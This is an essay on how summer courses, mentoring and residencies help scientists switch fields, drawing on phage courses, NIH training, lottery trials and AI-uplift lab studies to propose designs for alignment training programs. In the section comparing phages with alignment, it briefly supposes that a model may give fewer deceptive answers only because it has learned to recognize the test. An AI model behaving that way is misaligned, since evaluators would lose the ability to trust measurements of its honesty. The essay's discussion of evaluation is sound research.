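The historian David Kaiser describes one case, Feynman diagrams, in *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005). Physicists use these drawings to organize long calculations about electrons and light. Each point where a line for light meets a line for an electron contributes a factor of the electron's charge. A diagram of two electrons exchanging one particle of light has two such points, and a diagram of them exchanging two particles has four. Each extra pair of points makes a diagram's contribution smaller by a factor on the order of 137, so a physicist can draw and calculate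 only the simplest diagrams.

When Richard Feynman presented his diagrams in 1948, most of his audience was baffled. Freeman Dyson published explicit rules for them the following year, but Kaiser found that most early users had learned the diagrams from Feynman, Dyson, or someone who had worked with either man. Young theorists learned them at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and took them to their next universities. Physicists in the Soviet Union, who could read the journals but had little contact with Americans, adopted them later. Departments also developed their own ways of drawing and interpreting the diagrams.

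This pattern has other possible explanations. Physicists who knew Dyson were probably already more interested in his subject, and the Cold War cut Soviet physicists off from more than informal teaching. Personal contact may also have persuaded people that the diagrams were worth learning, as the week in Moscow persuaded the Scots to keep trying, and readers put up with more confusion when they already believe a method works.

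### What an instructor adds

In a teaching laboratory, students who watch an instructor notice things that the instructor would never think to mention, such as how close a capacitor sits to an electrode. The instructor also watches the students, so one at Woods Hole with a leaky seal can get help before wasting the evening, whereas Edward had to find his mistakes by repeating the whole procedure.

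Students also need to see what a good result looks like on an ordinary day. Papers are a poor guide because scientists publish their clearest images. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in November 2026, uses raw data partly because tests built from published figures may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of normal laboratory work.

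Finally, an instructor knows which failures to ignore. Suppose an experiment works one time in seven, even for an expert. The chance of ten failures in a row is then

(6 ÷ 7)¹⁰ = 21%

A beginner who expects a method to work every time will conclude after three or four failures that the method is wrong or that they have no talent for it. An instructor can tell them to keep trying, but also has to notice if they have forgotten an ingredient, in which case more attempts won't help.

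### Can a novice learn from a screen?

Kits, videos and better manuals have made many laboratory skills easier to learn, and AI assistants can now answer a beginner's questions at any hour. If the barrier is mostly relational knowledge, they should help a great deal.

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest trial, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Participants received training only in safety and, before the groups were formed, in how to use AI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

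So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The AI group got further on average, and its estimated chance of success, combined across tasks, was 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups called YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some techniques are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

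Growing cells without a mentor proved easier than experts had expected, which counts against the usual view of tacit knowledge. Of the people with only the internet, 55% managed it, as did 69% of those with AI. Experts had expected it to be hard because it requires sterile technique and an eye for healthy cells. The full sequence proved much harder than they had forecast. A co-author writing for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, points out that the trial's results reflect both what the models could do and how well beginners used them. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work.

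Poor manual skill did not explain all of the failures. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the AI group's notebooks and conversations for one of the tasks. The original analysis implied that 56 people had started the practical work with the right materials and that 12 of them (21%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 41%. Many of the others had received wrong advice from the AI on a step that required no laboratory skill. Newer models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a trial today might well find a larger benefit. The 29 may also have been more capable than the rest, which would make the practical work look easier than it was.

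A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory is too small to add much. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, report that three of five novices with AI completed a standard procedure on the first attempt, compared with one of five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favor about 26% of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, and the figures for second attempts are inconsistent. The pilot's most useful observation is that instructions from an earlier AI model, which the team tried and abandoned, repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have.

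An AI that can see the equipment should avoid that mistake. In *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded experts at work in a cleanroom and matched the recordings to each step of the written procedure. Novices then wore goggles that let an AI follow their movements, tell them what to do next and correct their errors. They performed about as well as experienced users, while novices with only the manual mostly failed. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes a similar system from Stanford and Princeton. Le Cong, one of its developers, said that after a week's training, he could not distinguish junior scientists' results from those of experts.

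The people who built the systems made both claims, and following prompts through a procedure is easier than doing it unaided a month later. Still, the goggles provide demonstration and immediate correction, as an instructor at the bench does, and they seem to work where text does not. If independent tests confirm this, bench courses will have lost part of their advantage in teaching standard techniques.

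### The tacit part of alignment research

No one seems to have traced how a method passes between alignment groups, as Collins did for the laser, so any account of the field's tacit knowledge has to rely on comparison. Running the code is probably the least tacit part, because a researcher can download another group's program and run the same experiment, while someone building a laser has to position the capacitor correctly. AI also helps with running code. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of 673 German IT apprentices access to AI. On tasks beyond their training, it raised their productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points, with no loss of immediate understanding.

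In a smaller trial of 52 developers, described in Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), those with AI help understood their work less well afterwards unless they had used it for explanations instead of handing over the task. This is some support for having newcomers write part of their code by hand, as ARENA does.

Spotting a misleading result is partly a matter of explicit knowledge. If a model answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly, the standard error is

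√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 4 percentage points

so a rival that scores 83 may be no better. Any statistics textbook explains this. It won't tell a beginner that a sudden drop in harmful answers may mean only that the grading program has stopped reading the answers properly. A colleague who has made that mistake will check for it first. Researchers can write such warnings down, and many do, but there are always more possible faults than anyone has time to check. Experience tells them where to start, much as it told the Scots to look at the grease.

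Choosing a problem is probably the hardest part to learn from text. Some indirect evidence comes from biology. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked what to do next. The agents interpreted past experiments well, but the best met only 41% of the criteria for the next step. When given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the necessary knowledge but had failed to see that it mattered, which looks like mismatched salience. The test comes from a startup and treats the laboratory's actual decision as the right answer, although another choice might have been as good.

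A mentor can pass on this kind of judgment by explaining why an idea is not worth three months of work. The laser builders Collins interviewed could prove their skill by switching on the laser, but an alignment researcher's sense of which problems matter has no comparable test, since nobody yet knows which work will keep very capable AI systems safe. Fellows who work closely with a mentor will pick up the mentor's habits, and some of these may have no better basis than turning off the lights around DNA.

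## Did the courses cause the field switches?

A summer course may not have caused scientists to change fields, even if they learn a difficult method best in person. Those who attended had already decided to give up a summer for it, and the organizers often picked them because they looked likely to succeed.

### Splitting the gap

Suppose a share *A* of a course's alumni enter the new field, compared with a share *N* of some group that did not attend. Let *C* be the share of the alumni who would have entered without the course. Nobody can observe *C* directly, but adding and subtracting it splits the gap between the groups into two parts:

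*A* − *N* = (*A* − *C*) + (*C* − *N*)

The training effect is *A* − *C*, and the selection effect is *C* − *N*.

In an invented example, 80 of 100 alumni enter the field, but 60 of them would have done so without the course. Of 100 rejected applicants, 30 enter. The gap between the groups is 50 percentage points, made up of a training effect of 20 points and a selection effect of 30. If each place cost $30,000, the organizers spent $37,500 per alumnus who entered the field, but $150,000 per alumnus who entered because of the course.

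The 20 is a net figure. The course might have attracted 25 people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field and put off 5 who would otherwise have entered. The figure also depends on the timing of the count. A person who would have switched two years later without the course adds to the figure one year after the course, but not three years after.

### Skill, decision, credential and contacts

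A course can affect whether a scientist switches fields in at least four ways: by teaching a new skill, helping the scientist decide whether to switch, providing a credential that employers trust, and introducing contacts who can help with a job.

Scientists who switch fields may not care whether a course helped them get a job by teaching them a skill or by giving them a credential. The difference should matter to others in the field, because a skill adds to the work the field can do, while a credential may only move a job from one qualified applicant to another.

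### Do short courses leave lasting skills?

The most discouraging evidence concerns skill. Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017), in *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students*, followed 294 students who began life science doctorates at 53 US institutions in 2014. Forty-eight had attended a boot camp of two days to two weeks or a summer program of four to eight weeks, shortly before or after their first year. Students submitted research proposals or reports they had written alone, before the doctorate and after its first and second years. Two experts graded each one without knowing who wrote it. The team also counted publications and asked students about their confidence and sense of belonging in research.

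Feldon and colleagues found no significant difference in any of 115 comparisons after correcting for the number of tests. Before the correction, two comparisons were significant at the usual 0.05 threshold in one version of the analysis and four in another, all in favor of students who had not attended. Chance alone would be expected to produce about six (115 × 0.05).

The study could still have missed a modest benefit. With groups of 48 and 246, the smallest difference that a single test has an 80% chance of detecting is about

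2.8 × √(1/48 + 1/246) ≈ 0.44 standard deviations

and the correction for multiple tests raises it further. A gain half that size would probably have gone unnoticed. The students were not assigned at random either, so universities may have sent those who most needed help, although adjusting for previous research experience and some other differences did not change the result. And a written report reveals little about whether its author can program, which 23 of the 48 had studied.

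Feldon and colleagues suggest that people remember more when they spread their practice out. They cite a study in which students who took a statistics course over six months did better than those who covered the same material in eight weeks. Learners often believe the opposite because they mistake intensity for effectiveness, which is a good reason to discount the enthusiastic ratings that alumni give to courses at Woods Hole and elsewhere. *The Otolaryngology boot camp*, a review of short, hands-on courses for trainees in ear, nose and throat surgery, finds benefits in the first six months but calls the lasting effects uncertain.

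Unlike scientists changing fields, these doctoral students were starting years of full-time training in the same field as the boot camp, so those who missed it had plenty of time to catch up. A physicist who skips a bench course may never get another chance to learn the technique, but one who takes the course and returns to a physics department may forget the technique sooner than the students would.

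### Two years at the National Institutes of Health

Much longer training does seem to have changed careers. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) studied 3,075 male physicians whom the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) interviewed for research training between 1965 and 1975. The program lasted two to three years and counted as military service, so during the Vietnam War it attracted physicians who might otherwise never have considered research. Anthony Fauci, who later directed the NIH's infectious disease institute, said he came because he "didn't have any choice", and thought he would otherwise have practiced medicine in New York.

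The comparison became possible in 2015, when an archivist found the unsuccessful candidates' index cards, which people had assumed were destroyed. Of the 1,929 physicians who attended, 69% went into research for their first job after training, compared with 46% of the 1,146 who did not attend. By their last recorded job, the shares had fallen to 52% and 30%, a gap of 22 percentage points, down from 23.

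Some of this gap was selection, since those who attended had more publications and more academic honors when they applied. Azoulay and colleagues therefore used each man's record to estimate his chance of attending, *e*, and in one version of the analysis gave each man who did not attend a weight of

*e* ÷ (1 − *e*)

A man who had a 75% chance of getting the training but missed out counts three times, while one who missed out with a 25% chance counts as a third of a person. This makes the two groups similar in their recorded characteristics. Weighting reduced the gap in first jobs from 23 points to between 16 and 18. If the records captured every relevant difference, most of the original gap was an effect of the training.

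After weighting, attendees also published about 70% more papers over their careers. Among physicians who started out in research, the difference was only about 30%. That smaller figure is not a reliable estimate of the program's effect, because the program influenced who became a researcher. Still, it suggests that much of the extra output came from moving people from clinical practice into research. A decision to do research, a respected name on a résumé, or an introduction from a mentor could each explain that move.

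The interviewers might have noticed promise that the records didn't show. Azoulay and colleagues tried to get around this problem with the draft lottery, which called men up by randomly drawn birthdays. But having a called number made no difference to who attended the program, so they could not use the lottery to compare men who attended by chance with similar men who didn't.

The researchers had to rely on less direct arguments. By one calculation, unrecorded differences would need to be about 1.7 times as influential as the recorded ones to explain away the effect on publications. The researchers also doubt that interviewers could identify future scientists. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, suspected that he got in because he had studied literature and his interviewer's wife was a poet. A better example comes from Houston, where a change in the law in 1979 forced a medical school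 to admit 50 students it had rejected after interviews, and those students did about as well as their classmates.

### How much do applications reveal?

More recent evidence comes from joint medical and research degrees (MD-PhDs). *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) examined college grades, admission test scores, the time between college and the program, and other measures for 4,659 alumni from across the United States and 593 graduates of two programs. None of these predicted performance during training, later research effort or eventual workplace, even in comparisons between the top and bottom fifths of students.

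The data include only people who were admitted, which makes any score look less informative, as it does for MATS fellows. *Validity of the Medical College Admission Test for predicting MD–PhD student outcomes*, an earlier study at Vanderbilt University, warns that its results do not apply to scores outside the range of its students. The MD-PhD results suggest that admissions committees have trouble ranking strong candidates, but they do not show that committees choose no better than chance from all applicants. If strong candidates are hard to rank, people just below the cutoff are a fair comparison group for people just above it, which supports the comparison in the NIH study.

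Of the groups in these studies, the NIH physicians most resemble migrating scientists. They were trained professionals, and moving from the clinic to the laboratory is close to a field switch. But their two years at the NIH were about 35 times as long as the phage course, and the war had gathered an unusual number of talented people there. Many of those who missed out also trained in research elsewhere, so the study compares the NIH with the next best option, often another research post. MATS followed by an extension is a closer match to the NIH program than any summer course is, although still less than half as long.

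The NIH study cannot show how much the length of training matters. Physicians who stayed for at least three years went on to publish more than those who stayed for two, but mentors had time to judge them and may have kept the best. *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program* compares a one-year program with a two-year one. Students in the longer program published more, but they were no more likely to enroll in graduate school.

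### Summer programs with places drawn by lot

Random selection by lottery removes the selection effect that the NIH study could only adjust for. Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2022), in *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees*, ran a lottery for 2,084 American high-school students who had applied to summer science and engineering programs at an elite technical university. Most were Black or Hispanic, and nearly all already planned to study science or engineering. The programs were a six-week residential course, a one-week residential course and a six-month online course with a short campus visit.

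In the control group, 52% earned a science or engineering degree within six years of leaving high school, compared with 64% of students offered either residential course and 55% of those offered the online one. Chance could easily explain the 3-point difference between the online and control groups. The residential estimates are also rough. One chart in the study shows gains of 10 to 11 points with standard errors of about 6, so true effects near zero or above 20 points would also fit the data.

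The organizers wanted their top-ranked applicants to get a place in one of the programs, so in most years those students drew lots among all three. Lower-ranked applicants drew lots between the online course and nothing. The estimate for the residential courses therefore has two steps:

residential − nothing = (residential − online) + (online − nothing)

The first difference comes from the stronger students and the second from the weaker ones, so their sum is right only if the online course would have helped both groups equally. Cohodes and colleagues checked this in several ways and found little sign of a problem, but a control group at every level would have been safer.

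They also looked for the reasons behind the gains. The big change was in where students applied to college. Only 32% of the control group applied to the host university, compared with 78% of those offered the six-week course. Students in the programs went to more selective colleges with higher graduation rates. The name of the six-week course may also have helped with admission to the host university. The programs did not increase interest in science, since 93% of both groups planned to study it. Students offered a place did slightly better on a calculus question, but the difference was not significant, and gains in study skills were small.

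This trial has the best design of the four studies, but its students are the least like scientists who switch fields. They were teenagers who had already chosen science, and the programs helped them stay in it. An experienced physicist considering biology faces a different choice. The trial still raises the possibility that a short course can change a career mainly by showing people where to apply and encouraging them to do it. In 2015 the six-week course cost about $15,000 per student and the one-week course about $2,000, yet their effects on science degrees were similar.

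### What the historical figures can bound

Most older courses recorded only *A*, the share of alumni who succeeded. Since *C* cannot be below 0%, the training effect cannot be larger than *A*. At least 30 of the roughly 130 students in the first ten phage courses became recognized in the field, so the effect there was at most about 23 percentage points. Three of the 346 early Les Houches students later won a Nobel Prize, so the effect on that outcome was less than one point. For MATS, *A* is 80%, so the effect could be as large as 80 points, which rules out very little. None of these figures sets a useful lower limit, because *C* could have been as high as *A* or higher.

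Dates can sometimes rule out a course as the cause of a person's switch. Leo Szilard and Maurice Wilkes had turned to their new subjects before they took their courses, so the courses may have given them skills or contacts but cannot have caused their decisions to switch.

Historians might get better evidence by comparing attendees with rejected applicants, as Azoulay and colleagues did. Cold Spring Harbor's cloning course turned away about 156 applicants in 1980, and historians could trace their careers if the laboratory has kept their forms. One class of 16 is too small for a reliable comparison, but ten classes would provide about 160 alumni. People like Gert-Jan van Ommen, who failed to get in one year and attended the next, would have to be analyzed separately.

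### A lottery among borderline applicants

Alignment programs could run a much better test now, because capable applicants outnumber places. The organizers would admit the clearly strongest candidates, turn down those who are not ready, and draw lots among the rest. The winners and losers of the draw would differ only by chance, so any later gap between them would estimate the effect of being offered a place.

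The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose half of the losers enter alignment research within two years, and the organizers want to detect a rise to 70% among the winners. With the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90 people.

Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take about 385 people per group, so a study of a small program could miss a worthwhile effect.

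At MATS, where fellows work with a particular mentor, the draw could be between pairs of candidates. A mentor with one place left would name two candidates who seemed equally good, and a coin toss would choose between them. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so if 30 mentors did this in each cohort, the trial would have its 90 pairs in a year. ARENA has fewer than 30 participants per course, so it would need several years or a partner.

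Some winners will decline, and some losers will get into a similar program elsewhere or reapply. If 90% of winners attend but 20% of losers find an equivalent place, a true effect of 20 points will appear as

20 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 14 points

and each group will need almost 190 people. The organizers must also keep comparing everyone according to the original draw. Dropping the winners who declined would bring selection back in.

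Surveys are a poor way to follow up. In the first long survey after the summer programs, 85% to 90% of students offered a place replied, compared with 65% of the control group. Public records work better. Azoulay and colleagues searched professional profiles, medical licenses and similar sources some four decades or more after the physicians had applied, and couldn't trace only 13 of them. A trial in alignment could check jobs and publications in the same way after one, three and five years to see whether applicants who weren't offered a place were catching up.

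To learn how a course leads people to switch fields, the organizers could ask winners and losers of the draw about their plans before it and again afterwards. They could also have experts grade a short research proposal from everyone without seeing names, as Feldon and colleagues did. If winners got more jobs but wrote no better proposals, credentials or contacts would more likely explain the difference. The organizers could test the value of a credential directly by giving a random half of the losers a public letter saying that they had reached the final round, though this would require a larger trial.

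### Fairness, cost and spillovers

Drawing lots between two candidates is fair if the selectors cannot tell which is better and applicants know about the draw before they apply. Some people will object to letting chance decide something that matters to a career, but a full program has to turn away the same number of people with or without a draw. If mentors have good reasons to prefer one candidate, they should choose that person and leave the pair out of the trial.

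The organizers may want to offer something to applicants who are not selected. A guaranteed place the following year would end the comparison after a year. An online course would preserve the comparison, but the trial would then measure only what the residency adds to the online course.

The draw costs almost nothing, and the program would have paid for the winners' places anyway. The main extra expense is staff time to follow about 180 people for several years. The result would apply to borderline candidates, and the strongest applicants might gain less because more of them would enter the field without help. The earlier studies are somewhat reassuring on this point, since the NIH program seemed to help physicians with no previous publications at least as much as the rest, and the six-week science course had similar effects on higher-ranked and lower-ranked students.

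Competition for jobs is a more serious problem, because a trial can find a large effect even when the field gains nobody. Suppose the 180 people in the draw, 90 winners and 90 losers, compete for 90 jobs, and each group would get 45 without the course. If the course helps winners take nine jobs that losers would otherwise have had, 54 winners (60%) and 36 losers (40%) end up employed. The trial would find an effect of 20 percentage points, but the field would still have only 90 researchers from the draw. Employers could help detect this by recording, for each winner they hire, whether they would otherwise have hired someone else or left the post empty.

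Spillovers can also hide a benefit. Winners may share notes and code with losers, much as van Ommen shared his report on cloning. The losers then do better, and the gap shrinks although the course has helped more people. Drawing lots among whole university departments would keep most of this sharing inside the winning group. But colleagues resemble one another, so the trial would need more people. With ten applicants per department and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' outcomes, the required number rises by a factor of

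1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45

or from 90 to about 130 per group. It would not solve the problem of competition for jobs, since people from every department apply for the same posts.

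## How the designs compare

Until someone runs a lottery among applicants, organizers can learn about design mainly by comparing past courses. A dash in the table means no reliable information is available.

| Program | Length | Class size | Share of applicants admitted | Main activity | Shared materials | What awaited graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phage course, 1945 | 3 weeks | 6 | – | Set experiments | Phages T1 to T7, *E. coli* B | Summer research on site, later yearly meetings and some posts at Caltech |
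| Yeast genetics, 1970 | 3 weeks | 10 | – | Set experiments | Yeast strains | – |
| Molecular cloning, 1980 | 3 weeks | 16 | 9% | Set experiments | Phage lambda, written protocols | A fast-growing industry |
| Synthetic biology, since 2013 | 2 weeks | 16 | – | Technique classes, then short projects | Plasmids, cell-free extracts | University and industry jobs |
| Neurobiology, Woods Hole, 2026 | 6 weeks | – | – | Technique practice, then projects | Recording rigs, microscopes | – |
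| Computational neuroscience, Woods Hole, 1989 | 4 weeks | 20 | 38% | Lectures and simulation | GENESIS simulator | – |
| Physiology, Woods Hole, after 2004 | 7 weeks | About 28 | – | Research projects | Cell lines prepared by staff | – |
| Moore School, 1946 | 8 weeks | 28 | By invitation | Lectures | EDVAC reports | Employers interested in computers |
| Les Houches, 1951 | 8 weeks | 25 to 35 | 18% | Lectures and discussion | Typed lecture notes | University posts, some with the founder's help |
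| Varenna, 1957 | 3 weeks | Over 40, plus 28 auditors | – | Lectures | Copied lecture notes | – |
| Telluride, 1997 | 3 weeks | 52 | 59% | Hardware projects | Koala robots, sensor chips | Later workshops |
| Santa Fe, 2025 | 4 weeks | About 50 | – | Lectures and team projects | Simulation methods | A network of colleagues, few posts |
| PIBBSS, 2022 | 18 weeks | 20 | – | Reading, then mentored research | Reading list | Alignment work or their old fields |
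| ARENA, summer 2026 | 5 weeks | 26 | 5% to 6% | Programming exercises | GPT-2, online exercises | Jobs and fellowships, some arranged beforehand |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | 120 | 5.5% | Mentored research | No common set | An extension for about three quarters |

Fifteen programs are too few for a statistical analysis, because seven design features, each present or absent, allow 128 combinations. The programs also measured success in different ways or not at all. A simpler test is to look for a course that did well without a given feature, which shows that the feature is unnecessary, although it may still help.

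### A common model system

Unlike the phage course, the redesigned Physiology course at Woods Hole had no model system, but it still did well. Its students worked on a variety of cells and proteins, and many later kept working on something they had first encountered there. A model system probably helps most after a course ends, when former students in different cities want to compare results.

Delbrück later tried to repeat his success with a different organism. From 1965 he led or joined eight workshops at Cold Spring Harbor on *Phycomyces*, a fungus whose stalks bend toward light. Each lasted about two months, and together they attracted more than 100 people, according to the memoir *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*. The workshops had the same leader and location as the phage course, used a standard organism, and ran nearly three times as long. But *Phycomyces* remained a minor organism in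 biology, while phages and yeast became widely used. This suggests that, besides a model system and a gifted teacher, a course needs an organism that helps answer questions many other scientists have.

A model system can also mislead students about what is typical. After the 1945 course, Phyllis Margaretten tried to grow a virus that the class had isolated from feces. It made no plaques without salt, and none on thinly poured plates unless she doubled the broth. She suggests in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1945) that the standard phages may have been easy to handle because researchers had thrown out the "difficult" ones early. Students who knew only the standard phages could easily have concluded that most viruses behave like them.

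### Exercises with checkable answers

ARENA, the phage course and the Neurobiology course all give students quick feedback. ARENA's exercises have known answers, as did most of the early phage experiments. The Neurobiology course does well without such exercises because its instructors can correct a student's technique.

An exercise with a known answer works best when someone nearby has made the same mistakes before, because feedback alone may not reveal the cause of a mistake. In the late summer of 1945, Jean Palmer tried to standardize a published method for staining strain B, the bacterium that all the phage workers used. Some slides came out very well. She could see which others had failed, but could only guess whether the cause was the stain, the cleanliness of the glass or small differences in timing.

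### Active researchers as teachers

Active researchers taught in nearly every program in the table. At Cold Spring Harbor they were also the students' neighbors. The laboratory's list of 28 summer investigators for 1945 includes all six phage students, along with Salvador Luria, Alfred Hershey and the evolutionary biologists Theodosius Dobzhansky and Ernst Mayr.

ARENA relies least on active researchers as teachers. Its participants learn mainly from prepared exercises and teaching assistants, and they still report large gains. Active researchers are hardest to replace when a method is so new that nobody else knows it, as with cloning in 1980. Once a method is established, other teachers can take over, as universities did with tumor viruses.

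### What isolation does

Les Houches put its students in mountain huts, far from any university. MATS fellows work in Berkeley and London, and alumni still rate their peers as the most valuable part of the program. This suggests that a program doesn't need to be remote for participants to benefit from each other. It is weaker evidence against having them live together, because MATS provides housing.

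The sociologists John Parker and Edward Hackett studied short, isolated research gatherings in *Hot Spots and Hot Moments in Scientific Collaborations and Social Movements* (2012). Hackett, Parker and colleagues cite that study in *The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work* (2017) for the view that intense, isolated and lasting contact builds trust, which helps scientists combine ideas from different fields. They also write that some isolated groups achieve in days what takes others months or years. That claim, which comes from earlier research by Hackett and others, is hard to test because no two groups work on the same problem.

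Citation counts allow a rougher test. Hackett, Leahey and colleagues (2021), in *Do synthesis centers synthesize*, examined two American centers where groups of 6 to 20 people meet for several days at a time over two or three years, away from their normal work. They compared 1,526 papers from the centers with almost 400,000 others, mostly from related fields. The centers' papers received about twice as many citations, and 12.7% of them were among the most cited 5%, compared with 5.9% of the other papers. With the numbers of authors, institutions and references held constant, along with the journal's influence, the coefficient for coming from a center was about 0.51 on a logarithmic scale, which means

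e^0.51 ≈ 1.67

or two thirds more citations. Isolation may not be the cause, because the centers chose the groups from competing proposals, and good proposals may lead to well-cited papers wherever people meet. But earlier fieldwork at the centers suggests one way that isolation could help newcomers. Younger scientists spoke to senior ones as equals, and members criticized one another sharply without the group falling apart.

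The same closeness can also narrow a group's thinking. Hackett, Parker and colleagues use Ludwik Fleck's term "thought style" for a group's shared way of seeing problems and judging answers. As a thought style settles, insiders and outsiders may stop understanding each other. In the citation study, the centers' papers covered slightly more topics than the others (6.75 against 6.18 on average), but the topics were closer together (an average distance of 0.417 against 0.461, on a scale from 0 to 1), which may be a sign of this narrowing. The groups seem to have been better at combining closely related subjects than distant ones, although their leaders may have invited people whose work already fitted together.

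Parker (2025) followed one close-knit group, the Resilience Alliance, for fifteen years. Its members developed a theory of how linked natural and human systems cope with disturbance, and often met on remote islands. *Interdisciplinary collaboration from diverse science teams can produce significant outcomes* explains that researchers now use "island time" for any short, concentrated meeting away from normal work. In the book's *Introduction*, Parker describes such groups as partly based on faith, which helps members defend an idea that most of their field rejects. This faith could presumably also help them defend an idea that is wrong.

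The Alliance later struggled to turn a circle of friends into a formal organization. Parker's chapter *Collapse* recounts how its members became polarized over what to do next, lost their ability to adapt and decided to disband. His account is unusually close to the events, but he also influenced the leaders' decisions when they asked for his advice. A summer course has some protection against this kind of decline because new students arrive every year. Its alumni network has less protection, especially if the same people teach, fund and hire one another.

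Participants may be able to build trust without living together on an island. *Catalyzing collaboration through intentional design* describes a short conference on computer models of patients, where the organizers report that newly formed teams were working productively within hours. This is weak evidence because they were judging their own event, but it suggests that planned group work can replace some of the benefits of living together.

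### Manuals, meetings and posts

The cloning manual brought a course's methods to many thousands of people who never attended. The Moore School course did well even though no book came out promptly, since Maurice Wilkes began building EDSAC before any of the lectures were in print. A manual seems to matter most to people who could not get a place on a course.

The phage workers had a yearly meeting as well as a course. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Annual Report* (1964) and *Annual Report* (1965) each list both for the same year, so a former student could come back and meet the next class. The meeting continued for decades after the course ended. At the 59th meeting, graduate students mixed with Nobel laureates over evening drinks, according to LabLit, a magazine about laboratory life.

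The Moore School held its course only once, but Wilkes later held his own meetings in Cambridge every two weeks. People who build a field seem to need regular contact, but the course's organizers don't have to arrange it. In *Scientific conferences, socialization, and the Covid-19 pandemic*, a gravitational-wave physicist says that in person, a new collaboration takes ten minutes to arrange and it is obvious who is really interested. Another estimates that an hour in a conference room replaced weeks of email. These are impressions, but they fit what Joaquin Luttinger said about theorists at Les Houches.

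A place to work afterward is harder to do without. Delbrück's laboratory at Caltech gave phage recruits somewhere to work all year, and MATS offers most fellows an extension. The synthetic biology course has no such arrangement, yet most of its alumni work in related jobs because universities and companies were already hiring. James Spudich created his own opportunity by using a grant for research on bacterial spores to study muscle proteins. Newcomers have fewer such options in a field with few employers. Santa Fe alumni often return to their old departments, which may be what they want but rarely means changing fields.

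### Does the comparison with phages fit alignment?

Phage researchers agreed on a measure, the plaque count, and had results by the next day. Alignment researchers have no such measure of the property they care about most. If a model gives fewer deceptive answers after some training, it may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognize the test. Researchers disagree about which measurements could distinguish the two, and about whether findings from current models will hold for much more capable ones. A beginner can therefore do every step of an experiment correctly and still not know whether the result matters.

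Alignment researchers have some advantages that phage workers lacked. Anyone can download an open model such as GPT-2 and run another group's code on it the same day. Every copy of the model is identical, whereas phages mutate. In ARENA's exercises, a programming mistake shows up within seconds, while phage workers had to wait much longer for plaques to appear.

The phage workers did not agree on everything either, and plaque counts could not show what genes were made of. But their agreement on this small measurement was useful long before anyone could answer such large questions.

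Much of the value of studying a convenient system depends on whether the results apply to more difficult ones. Phages turned out to be a good choice partly because they store genes in DNA, as bacteria and people do. Nobody knows how far a small open model resembles the most capable models, whose developers usually keep the internal values private. Margaretten's warning applies here, because researchers who study the models that are easiest to handle may miss the behavior that makes other models dangerous.

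This objection is much stronger against a "treaty" for research than against one for teaching. A student who studies how GPT-2 works learns to run controlled experiments and notice faulty ones, even if GPT-2 poses no danger. If researchers all agreed to study a few small models, they might get comparable results but still learn little about the systems that worry them.

### Three weeks or twelve

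The 1945 phage course scheduled 18 half-days, or 72 hours at four hours each, presumably with Delbrück or an assistant close by for most of that time. A MATS fellow who works 40 hours a week works 480 hours over twelve weeks, but can count on only about 12 hours with the mentor. Even with a research manager's help, the fellow works alone much more than a phage student did.

The short course is therefore better suited to technique, and three weeks is also enough to learn a field's vocabulary.

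Learning to choose a research question takes longer because it requires failed attempts. Suppose a newcomer needs two weeks to find out whether an idea works, and one idea in four does. Three weeks allow one complete attempt, with a 25% chance of success. Twelve weeks allow six, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.75⁶ = 82%

If coding agents cut each attempt to one week, the three-week student would have three attempts and a 58% chance. These numbers are invented, but faster tools could make short projects more worthwhile in this way. The tools don't shorten the time a mentor needs to explain why an idea was poor, or to see enough of someone's work to write a useful reference.

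A scientist who changes fields probably needs a short course followed by a residency. In its first summer, PIBBSS found that some fellows didn't know enough machine learning for their projects. Skills learned in a short course are likely to fade if they aren't used, so the residency should start soon after the course ends.

### Design choices for alignment programs

The comparison favors eight choices, listed roughly from the best supported to the least.

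- Keep experienced people in the room while newcomers learn a technique. Support is fairly strong, because studies of laser building and sapphire measurements agree with decades of practice at Woods Hole. None of this evidence comes from alignment research.
- Publish the exercises, with common mistakes and the number of attempts an expert needs. The cloning manual is good evidence that written instructions spread a method widely. There is less evidence that they can replace a teacher.
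- Follow a short course with several months of mentored research. Support is moderate. The studies of physicians at the National Institutes of Health and of doctoral boot camps both point this way, but no one has randomly assigned scientists to a short or a long program.
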